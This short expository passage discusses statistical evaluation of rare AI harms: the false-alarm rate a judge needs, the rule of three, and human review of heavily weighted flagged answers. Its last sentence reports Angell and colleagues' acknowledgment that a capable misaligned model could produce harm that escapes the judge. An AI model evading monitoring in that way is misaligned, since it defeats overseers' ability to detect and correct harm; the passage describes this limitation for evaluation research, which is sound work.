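A tester who wants to measure a risk of one in a million needs a judge with an even lower rate of false alarms. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million harmless answers with no false alarms. It takes less work to have people read the flagged answers with the largest weights and remove the mistakes from the estimate. This doesn't help with harmful answers that the judge misses, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that escapes detection.
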